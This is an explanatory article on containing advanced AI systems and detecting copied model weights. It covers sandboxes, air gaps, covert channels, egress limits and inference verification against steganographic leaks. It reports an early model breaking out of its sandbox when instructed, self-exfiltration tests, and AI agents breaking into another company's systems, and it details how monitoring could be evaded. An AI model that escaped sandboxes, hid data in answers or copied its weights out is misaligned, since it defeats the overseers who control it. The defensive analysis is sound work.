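# Containing an advanced AI system and detecting copies of its weights

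## What is being contained, and what can be copied

AI containment, or boxing, means limiting an AI system's effects on the world by restricting what the system can reach and who can receive its output. Weight security means preventing anyone other than the owner from copying the files that make up a trained AI model. The two overlap when the AI system itself might copy those files, because a copy running on an outsider's computer is beyond any containment the developer built.

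### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them, called the architecture. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode whatever the model can do.

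Inference means running the trained model. Software splits a user's question into tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a company can load the same file onto thousands of machines and run the same model on each.

Someone who copies a model's finished weights avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. According to RAND, a thief would need only computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of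 the weights.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, show how little else is needed to run a model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the team behind vLLM, a free program for inference, had instructions ready. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a single command that starts the model on eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Running a stolen proprietary model would be harder, since public software may not support its architecture, but adding that support is a programming job that would cost little compared with training.

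A company that serves a model from its own machines can log requests, block some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy running elsewhere. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out that thieves can also remove the safety training that a developer added before release. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on protecting AI companies against the most capable states.

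How large is the file? Developers commonly store each weight as a two-byte number, so for a model with one trillion weights the sum is:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. At two bytes each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. Rounding the weights more coarsely, a common way to save memory, would reduce this to 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each.

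Two terabytes fit on a portable drive. Sending them over a network takes under half an hour at ten gigabits per second and about six months at one megabit per second. RAND considers the size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) an advantage for the defender, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The defender has no such advantage with the architecture, which is so much smaller that an engineer can memorise it and leave.

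### Where the copies are

An AI company keeps many copies of its weights. Most are in data centers, though Thiergart said in 2025 that some were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected companies to scale back. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, mention development environments and backups as further targets, but their main concern is the inference servers. These must hold the weights to answer requests, and they must also send data to the outside world all day, often hundreds of gigabytes of it. A company can lock away a backup, but it has to keep its inference servers connected to customers to stay in business.

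*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top of RAND's five-step security scale, lists other work that also needs the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). People in most other roles need less access. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so a company can instead give them an interface that takes questions and returns answers.

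Copying weights is routine. A company does it whenever it adds an inference server or makes a backup, so anyone looking for theft has to pick out one illegitimate copy among many legitimate ones.

### Theft, self-exfiltration and sandbox escape

News reports tend to use "escape" and "leak" loosely, for events that have little in common.

People may steal the weights. The thief can be an employee, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and the model plays no part except as loot. It has happened to a leading model once already, or twice on a looser count, according to RAND, which cites press reports on a leak from Meta in March 2023 and another from the French company Mistral in January 2024. (Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, passes on capability too, but it copies no weights.)

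A model may copy out its own weights. This is called self-exfiltration, from the security term for moving data out of a system without authorisation. Thiergart and colleagues class it as a distinct form of insider threat. They say defences built against foreign states would largely work against it too, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it. Companies test whether their models are inclined to self-exfiltrate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's tests, records that specialists tried to get an early version to exfiltrate weights and that it refused even under pressure. The refusal came from a 24-hour check that Anthropic itself called coarse, and it is evidence only of what the model tends to do, not of what it could do.

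An agent may also leave its sandbox while the weights stay where they were. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running programs, editing files or sending requests to other computers. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to contain those actions. The same system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, and gained broad access to the internet on the way. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and that the model showed no ability to reach the weights.

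The developer's options afterwards depend on which of these has happened. An agent outside its sandbox still needs its developer's inference servers for every step, and the developer can switch those off. Programs that the agent left on other machines may keep running, but without the model behind them. Anthropic writes that a model would need its own weights to operate fully independently of the company. Once someone else has a working copy of the weights, the developer cannot switch it off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Such a quarantine covers only the copies that a company knows about.

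### The machine an agent controls

The separation described in Anthropic's footnote is typical. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The model, running on an inference server, writes a command as text. A control program reads the text and sends the command to the sandbox, which executes it and returns the result as text. The control program passes that text to the model, and the cycle repeats.

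| Part of the system | What happens there | Holds the weights? | Runs the agent's commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Produces the model's next words | Yes | No |
| Control program | Passes commands on and brings results back | No | No |
| Sandbox | Runs code and edits files | No | Yes |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds its tests this way. In UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the control program runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, and inference happens elsewhere. Commercial products use the same design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a product that separates the "brain", meaning the model and its control program, from the "hands", meaning sandboxes and tools. An earlier version had the control program and the sandbox in one container, so code that the model wrote ran beside access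 credentials. Anyone who obtained those could have started new, unrestricted sessions. The redesign put the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. This qualifies the picture above, because an agent without its weights could still keep running for a while on somebody's account.

Not every setup keeps the parts separate. When a hobbyist runs an open-weight model and its tools on one computer, the agent's commands operate on the same disk that stores the weights. AI companies also increasingly use agents for research on AI models, which tends to happen near the weights. The draft SL5 standard therefore places experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that contain the only systems with direct access to the weights. After July 2026, OpenAI included tighter control of access to weights in its list of repairs, along with better sandboxes.

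### Sandbox, air gap and channel

Sandboxes vary widely in strength. UK AISI rates them on three things: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer that hosts it, and what the model can reach over the network. A sandbox may be strict on one and lax on another. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". It had switched off internet access for some tasks but left the agents a route to an internal service for installing software.

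An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. The draft SL5 standard requires one around the whole network on which a company develops its most sensitive models. Machines inside may still exchange data, even between buildings over encrypted links, and screened data from outside comes in because models need training data. An air gap therefore removes one important kind of path between the system and the outside, but not all of them.

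Such a path is called a channel, a general term for any route, intended or not, by which information leaves a system. The term goes back to Lampson (1973). *A Note on the Confinement Problem* considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, as one might with tax software. The program can harm the customer by doing its job badly, in which case the wrong results are evidence. It can also pass the data to the program's owner, and Lampson wrote that there will then generally be "no indication" that anything has happened. He defined the confinement problem as how to run an arbitrary program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except its caller.

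Lampson sorted the channels into three kinds. Storage channels consist of storage that the confined program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, are ones the owner has to see, and they could carry a hidden message. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is, were not meant for communication.

His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program cannot call any other program. This would work, but he dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even routine dealings with the operating system can leak information. The alternative was to trust the operating system, list every channel and block each one. He conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and the field still faces this difficulty. For customers who could tolerate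 some leakage, he suggested the easier measure of capping how much information a covert channel can carry.

Limiting how much data can leak protects weights better than most secrets because weights are so large. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of a bill could reduce its hidden message to a few bits or tens of bits, which is enough to reveal a short password. At ten bits per bill, a thief would need 1.6 trillion bills to copy two terabytes of weights (16 trillion bits).

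### From confinement to boxing

Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* defines boxing as the attempt to isolate a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the outside world except through limited communication with a human liaison. It traces the methods to two papers, *Thinking inside the box* and *Leakproofing the Singularity*, and lists physical isolation, limits on input and output, and periodic memory resets among them. Much of the list overlaps with Lampson's earlier work, which also required that a confined program remember nothing from one call to the next.

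Boxing has a broader aim than Lampson's, which was to keep data in. It is meant to contain a system's effects, including those of an answer that a person reads and acts on. That person therefore becomes a potential weakness. Lampson's customer might be careless, but Lampson had no reason in 1973 to consider whether a billing program could persuade him to do something. The liaison in a boxing scheme, often called the gatekeeper, can release the system or pass on its output, and Bloom and Multicore treat the possibility that the AI persuades this person as a challenge on a par with the technical barriers.

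### Two questions and four positions

Would anyone notice if a model's weights had been copied out?

- Some hold that a copy can leave no trace, since the original stays in place and an intruder who controls a machine may control its records as well.
- Others, Rinberg and colleagues among them, hold that a company can limit and check what leaves its servers until theft becomes either visible or too slow to be worth the trouble.

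Can an isolated environment hold a very capable AI system?

- One camp answers that no box will hold a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that strong containment can at most, in Thiergart's phrase, "buy time".
- The opposing camp regards containment as an engineering problem, which layers of isolation, narrow outputs and constant monitoring can solve well enough for people to get useful work out of the system.

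## The view that a copy can leave no trace

Some people doubt that anyone would notice a stolen copy of a model's weights, because copying a file means reading it, and reading need not change the original. The owner still has the file afterwards, and the model answers customers as it did before. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on an interview with two of the researchers behind RAND's study of weight security, says that an advanced intruder can get in, take the weights and leave the original unaltered, so weights "could be stolen and misused without anyone being aware".

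Since nothing is missing, the owner has to look for other evidence. Copying may have left traces in access records, network traffic or the behaviour of the people involved, or the copy may later turn up in someone else's possession. On this view, any of this evidence can be absent, ambiguous or unread, and occasionally all of it will be.

### Evidence that is absent, ambiguous or unread

Records of a break-in can be missing for ordinary reasons. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the break-ins that Google's Mandiant division investigated over the past year, reports that espionage groups deliberately settle on equipment such as routers, which typically lacks standard monitoring software and keeps little for an investigator to examine. Some of these intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. An investigator who arrived on day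 400 could read back only to day 310, so the logs would no longer show a file copied in the first month.

Even when a record survives, it may prove little, because legitimate copying is so common. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that ordinary training alone puts many copies of a model on many chips. A log entry showing that somebody read the whole file is therefore usually a record of routine work. Employees' conduct is also weak evidence, since most of those who work strange hours or think about leaving have stolen nothing.

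Then there is the volume. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reported from a trial in 2026 that one of Google's monitoring systems captures about 3 trillion data points a day on what employees do. Software that tracks only uploads and downloads still records 6 million events a day. No security team can read that much. It reads what its filters pick out, and a filter built for one kind of theft can miss another. (OpenAI, too, was late to notice what some of its own agents were doing in 2026.)

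Whether anyone discovers the copy depends mostly on what the thief does with it. Posting the weights online would reveal the theft immediately, but an intelligence service running the model in its own data center would have strong reasons to keep it secret. A thief who sold access to the model might be caught if customers recognized its answers. Even a close resemblance would not be conclusive, though, because a rival can make its own model answer similarly through distillation, which means training it on the original model's outputs, without stealing any weights.

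### Plutonium, chips and weights

Nuclear material is easier to track than model weights. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time, so stealing it leaves the owner a kilogram short. Inspectors can weigh the stock and compare it with the records. Measurement error can hide a small theft, but a large one will show up even if the guards missed it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who checked every bit of the original still couldn't tell whether a copy existed.

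Computer chips are like plutonium in this respect, and the literature on verifying AI treaties relies heavily on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Its method for chips needs no new technology. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

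They have fewer solutions for models. They write that many policy goals depend on monitoring every copy of a deployed model, which is difficult because the monitors would have to know everywhere the model runs. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and to monitor that data center closely. Nobody would then have to search the world for copies, but the security has to be in place before anyone makes one.

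A promise to delete a model is hard to verify for the same reason. Suppose a government finds that a model it has trained is catastrophically dangerous and wants to assure a rival that the model has been destroyed. It can erase the file in front of the rival's inspectors and let them search every disk in its data centers, but there could still be a copy on a portable drive in somebody's desk. *The Closing Window* concludes that it could be infeasible to prove to other states that all copies were gone, "even if they had been", and calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run might not prove deletion, because someone could have copied the weights by a route that the logs did not cover, and the developer has the best opportunity to do so.

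An honest government that deletes its model therefore gets little credit for it, which weakens its reason to delete the model at all. *The Closing Window* recommends that other states act as though the model still exists. They should at least monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for weights being moved out. The paper adds that even this may not be enough, since the weights may have been moved out before the monitoring began.

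If nobody can count the copies, inspectors can still try to check how people use their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends methods for checking training runs to large-scale inference, with the goal of verifying that large-scale development and deployment comply with agreed rules. This would help against a thief who wanted to serve a stolen model to millions of users, because such a service needs many chips.

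It would help much less against a small operation. Scher and Thiergart worry about treaty violators who split a big training run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and they think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Running a model can take far fewer chips than that. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K3 runs on eight.

An employee may know of a copy that no inspector could find. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about evidence from people, and they expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims, including claims about AI models.

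### What a silent alarm is worth

An owner can take some comfort from alarms that have not gone off, and a made-up example shows roughly how much.

Imagine 1,000 AI companies, and suppose that thieves have copied the weights of 100 of them, so that any one company has a 10% chance of being a victim. Suppose also that a theft sets off an alarm 60% of the time, and that there are no false alarms. Then 60 of the victims hear an alarm and 40 hear nothing. The other 900 companies hear nothing either. Among the 940 companies with silent alarms, the share of victims is:

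40 ÷ (40 + 900) ≈ 4.3%

The silence has lowered the chance of theft from 10% to about 4%, which is worth having but is a long way from zero. The result depends heavily on how good the alarms are:

| Chance that a theft raises an alarm | Chance of theft if no alarm has sounded |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative, and a real company would struggle to say which row applies to it. It can have its own staff simulate thefts and measure how often the alarms catch them, but the results are a poor guide to how the alarms would perform against a more skilled thief. The row that applies also changes with time. If alarms tend to sound months after a theft, a week without one is very weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

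Real alarms also go off when nothing has been stolen. If 5% of the 900 untouched companies get a false alarm, there are 45 false alarms and 60 genuine ones, so an investigator who took every alarm for a theft would be wrong about 43% of the time. With that many false alarms, a security team can easily get used to closing cases.

### Three cases on the public record

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a June 2023 letter that the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, within days. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* traced the download to a post on the forum 4chan. Meta did not deny the leak, and it appeared to be asking websites to take copies down. Nobody had to detect the leak, because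 the leaker made it public. The senators asked Meta how many researchers had received the weights, what safeguards it had used, and what it had done since to track where the model went.

The Mistral leak was similar. VentureBeat reported that around January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar model to the sharing site Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it did unusually well on tests, and its page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models. One researcher wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantizing means rounding weights more coarsely).

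Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized, watermarked version of an old model. A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy's origin, can help trace a leak, but only after somebody has found the copy.

In both cases the company itself had given the weights to outsiders, and the leaker wanted everyone to have them, so neither case is much evidence about a thief who breaks in and keeps quiet.

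The Google case is more instructive about detection, although it concerned a different kind of secret. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied confidential documents about the chips, networking and software Google uses to train and run large models. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes the stolen secrets in some detail and doesn't mention weights. Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The Department of Justice first charged him over more than 500 files, and prosecutors later put the total at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages.

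Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees. They suspected that he was planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. According to The Wire China, Ding denied having another job and signed a "self-deletion affidavit" affirming that he had deleted any confidential documents on his own devices. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China during the call, but Google had missed that its records showed his badge and his laptop on different continents.

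The affidavit proved worthless. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He gave notice on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing the affidavit.

The engineer was caught because he had pitched his own start-up at an investor event in Beijing in November, and somebody outside Google told the company about it in late December. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) quotes the indictment as giving the same account. Google suspended his access within an hour or so. Its investigators then searched the activity logs from his laptop and found hundreds of uploads, the earliest 19 months old.

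A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but let the seven trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Miller (2026) reported in September, in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. By October 19 Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

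At trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. He may never have done so, but officers who search a person's house and devices can report only the copies they find there.

### Counting only what someone discovered

All three cases came to light through public acts. In two, a leaker posted a model on the internet, and in the third, Ding advertised his expertise to investors. The record would look the same whether quiet thefts were common but undiscovered or hardly ever happened, so the known cases cannot show which is true. RAND's count of one leading model leaked, or arguably two, is therefore a minimum.

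RAND met the same problem when it listed ways to steal weights. It looked for evidence that someone had used each method against a real computer system. For a few advanced methods that states use, it had to rely on several experts who said such attacks had happened but the evidence was not public.

Self-exfiltration would be even harder to discover in these ways, because a model has no colleague who might report it and no start-up to promote. But the model would need hardware to run on, and the owner of that hardware might notice.

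There is much more data on ordinary break-ins, but it has the same bias. Kutscher's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. The median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations, up from 43%, and learned of the intrusion from somebody else in the rest.

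An intruder who sent data continuously for 122 days at one megabit per second, a slow connection by current standards, could move about 1.3 terabytes. That is roughly two-thirds of a two-terabyte model, or all of it if the intruder first halved its size by rounding the weights. The 122-day figure is the median for spies who were eventually found, so it excludes those who are still inside or who left unnoticed.

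### How often copying does leave a trace

It is hard to dispute that weights can be copied without a trace, since copying need not change the original file. The argument is much weaker as a claim about what usually happens, because a thief also has to gain access to a machine, read a very large file and send it somewhere, and each of those steps normally leaves a record. Erasing one record can create another if the owner keeps logs on a separate machine that the intruder does not control.

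Kutscher's numbers support this more moderate reading. Half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated were discovered within two weeks, and victims are getting better at finding them on their own. Ding's uploads were in Google's logs all along, but the company at first had no reason to look for them. Once it had one, it took about a week to find them and go to the FBI.

Ding also took far less data than a set of weights contains. A few hundred document files are easy to overlook among millions of daily uploads and downloads, but two terabytes should stand out, at least if they leave quickly. RAND saw this advantage in the size of the weights, and an owner can build on it before any theft, for example by capping how much data may leave the servers and by re-running the model to check that its answers contain no hidden data.

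## The view that theft of weights can be made slow and visible

People who hold this view reply that a copy of the weights is useless to a thief until it leaves the owner's data center. Unless the thief carries it out on a disk, it has to travel over network links that the owner controls. The weights are so large that if the owner limits how fast data can leave, the theft takes a long time, and the security team has a chance to notice it and cut the connection.

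Watching those links is fairly cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that all network traffic between a data center and the outside world crosses the edge of the site on a small number of optical fibers. Network taps, which copy passing traffic without interrupting it, would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the data center if installed there. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the machines inside would add an estimated 0.2% to 1.5%. Cankaya is writing about taps for treaty inspectors, but an owner could also use them to watch for theft.

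### Size divided by rate

The shortest time in which a thief can send the weights out is:

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data may leave

The owner can't do much about the size of the weights, but can set an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one for model weights in Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He gave a chance of about 60% that restricting uploads and compressing the model's answers would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees.

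The main attraction of a limit on outgoing data is that it works even if no one foresees the thief's methods. If the only wire out of a machine can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder with complete control of the machine can send no more than that. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 days to send out at one gigabyte a day, and added that compression could shorten this.

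Compressing the weights could greatly shorten the time needed to steal them. Estimates for compression designed for theft range from 16-fold to 100-fold, with little loss in model quality. The table uses the 16-fold figure.

| Data allowed out per day | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2 days | 3 hours |
| 100 gigabytes | 20 days | 30 hours |
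| 1 gigabyte | 2,000 days | 125 days |
| 100 megabytes | 20,000 days | 1,250 days |

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds at which weights could leak. A fast leak finishes before anyone can intervene, as when 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, and a security team has a good chance of stopping it because many data center operators respond to incidents within hours or days. A slow leak takes months or years. At 1% of the weights per month, a thief would need more than eight years to get the whole model, which would have little commercial value by then.

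Rinberg (2026) explains in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that egress limits are meant to turn fast leaks into intermediate-speed ones. Monitoring and incident response should then force a thief who wants to stay hidden to slow down further, until the theft is no longer worth the trouble.

### Egress limits in practice

Anthropic adopted the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security measures, but gives no figure for the limit. It calls the controls more experimental than the other main measures. To introduce them, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how, which had already helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It expected the limits to become so low over time that even a thief who had broken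 into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed.

Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. The 2025 measures were aimed at criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They left out states that target the company specifically, as well as insiders with lasting access to the weights. (The draft SL5 standard, which does have such states in mind, also caps the bandwidth out of its weight enclaves.)

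Anthropic's reason for the new measures also shows a weakness in the argument that slow leaks are harmless. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A copy that took 200 days to steal would give the same help, even if newer models were much better by then. So a slow theft may be acceptable to a company worried about competitors but still dangerous for everyone else, although the delay would give governments some time to prepare.

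In practice, an egress limit can't be lower than the amount of data that customers need. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model takes up about a terabyte, so with the limit alone, stealing the weights would take about a day. A reader of Rinberg's post suggested higher figures, one to ten terabytes for both the weights and each data center's daily output, and Rinberg largely agreed. With those ranges, the theft could take anywhere from a few hours to ten days.

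Another reader asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Surely they would. The one-day figure assumes that stolen data takes up all the outgoing traffic, leaving no room for real answers. A thief who could use only a tenth of it would need ten days. A limit on outgoing traffic and a monitoring system therefore reinforce each other, since the thief can go faster only by disrupting more of the service, which makes the theft easier to notice.

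The owner can also shrink the legitimate traffic and lower the limit accordingly. Text compresses better than weights do. Rinberg and his co-authors used a language model, adapted to different subjects, to compress real conversations between people and chatbots to 9% of their original size. With the limit lowered to match, a theft that would have taken one day would take about 11. Asking a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced solutions to mathematics and programming problems to about 3% of their original size. That would lengthen the theft to roughly 33 days, though customers would then get the gist of an answer instead of its exact words.

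The most extreme version resembles the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the protected area attempts a problem, sends ten yes-or-no questions to the large model inside, and then revises its answer, so only ten bits have to leave. Claude Haiku, the small model in the experiments, closed 23% to 72% of the gap to Claude Opus on easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Customers who pay for the large model would presumably want more accurate answers than this, and Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

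All of this concerns text. Karvonen expects images and audio to be harder to deal with.

### Replaying an answer

Since the company can't close the channel that carries answers to customers, it can instead check what goes through it. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who has taken over an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. An accomplice posing as a customer then collects them. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

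Karvonen earlier proposed filtering answers by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Raw data in place of an answer would be very surprising. The filter could tolerate many mistakes. If the company let 100 megabytes of flagged text through every day, a thief relying on that allowance would need 20,000 days to steal the weights. But a text can carry hidden data and still read normally. To catch that, the checker has to know which answer the model should have given, not just which answers are plausible.

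Language models choose their words partly at random, but a computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the model's random choices.

In inference verification, the company logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model. A separate server running a trusted copy of the model picks logged answers at random and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position. It then compares these tokens with the ones the customer received. If too many differ, the security team investigates.

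The experiments used vLLM, which picks each token by a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. For every candidate token *i*, the software takes the logarithm of its probability, *p*, and adds a random offset, *g*, which depends on the seed. The candidate with the highest total wins:

prescribed token = the *i* with the largest value of (log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)

The offsets follow a particular probability distribution, the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that over many draws each token wins as often as its probability requires. Here is a made-up example for the next word after "the cat sat on the":

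| Candidate | Probability | Logarithm | Offset from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 60% | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| sofa | 30% | −1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| roof | 10% | −2.30 | 0.40 | −1.90 |

With this seed, an uncompromised server should output "sofa". If the log shows "mat", something may be wrong, even though "mat" is the more likely word and would look normal to a reader.

The checking server reads in the complete answer and calculates the model's prediction at every position in one pass, each time based on the preceding words the customer received. It doesn't generate the answer again, because a single different word near the beginning could change the rest of the text and make it impossible to compare. Reading the answer in is also typically three to ten times as efficient as generating text.

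Checking a random sample of answers can also be enough. If 1% of all answers contain hidden data, the chance that a random sample of 460 includes none of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%. One such answer may not prove anything, but Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a sample of 12,460 will include at least 100 with 99% probability. A large service produces that many answers very quickly.

### Why honest servers fail the test

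Because of rounding, two servers that are working correctly and have not been tampered with sometimes produce different tokens from the same seed, so a mismatch in a replay does not prove tampering or a fault.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a calculator that rounds every result to three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. The chips that run language models add up huge quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the type of chip, shortcuts in the software and, most of all, how many requests the server is handling at the time.

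Such differences are tiny and usually don't change which token comes first. In the table above, "sofa" leads by 0.21, far too much for a rounding error to overturn. But if its offset had been 0.90 instead of 1.10, it would have led "mat" by less than 0.01, and another machine might well have put "mat" first. Mismatches caused by rounding therefore mostly happen where the two leading tokens are almost tied.

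Differences between a model's answers to the same prompt with the same seed are also rare. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with a fixed seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and compared the answers word by word. At about 95% of the points in the text, all the answers that had agreed so far continued with the same word. The figure was 99.8% for a Llama model on their own hardware, where they controlled the conditions.

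### How much could still leak

Honest noise leaves room for dishonesty, because a checker that tolerates some mismatches has to tolerate them from an intruder as well. Rinberg and colleagues measure that room in bits. A free choice among all the tokens in a typical vocabulary can carry about 16 bits of information. If the checker would accept only one token at some position, then the intruder has no choice there, and the position carries nothing. If it would accept two, the position can carry one bit. Adding up these amounts over a whole answer gives a ceiling on what it can hide:

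hidden bits ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

The ceiling is low because about 2% of positions in the experiments had more than one plausible token. If each of those had exactly two, the average capacity would be roughly 0.02 bits per token, about 0.1% of 16 bits.

This approach is strong because the ceiling applies to any method an intruder might use to hide the data, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It holds even if an accomplice knows the seed and can calculate the model's probabilities. The researchers also prove tighter ceilings for accomplices who don't have the seed.

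They estimated the ceiling for four open-weight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. The checker classed a token as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it, suspicious if rounding could not but the model had ranked the token among its top candidates, and dangerous otherwise.

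For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the ceiling came to less than 0.5% of what the answers could have carried without any checks. That would slow a thief down by a factor of at least 200. The paper's example is a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day:

without checks: 1,000 GB ÷ 1,000 GB per day = 1 day

with checks: 1,000 GB ÷ 5 GB per day = 200 days

The researchers' estimate of 200 days assumes that the weights can't be compressed. If a thief compressed them 16-fold, the theft would take 12 or 13 days, which would make it an intermediate leak rather than a slow one. On the other hand, the estimate also assumes that every answer from the service carries as much hidden data as the checker could miss. No real thief is likely to get close to that, so a real theft would probably take longer than calculated.

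The test conditions leave other uncertainties. The models had at most 30 billion weights, while frontier models can have trillions. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, made the results slightly worse. The prompts were also ordinary, and the researchers say an intruder might find others that leave more room for hidden data. Many companies speed up inference with a small model that drafts text for the large one to check. The researchers think they could extend their method to this setup but didn't test it.

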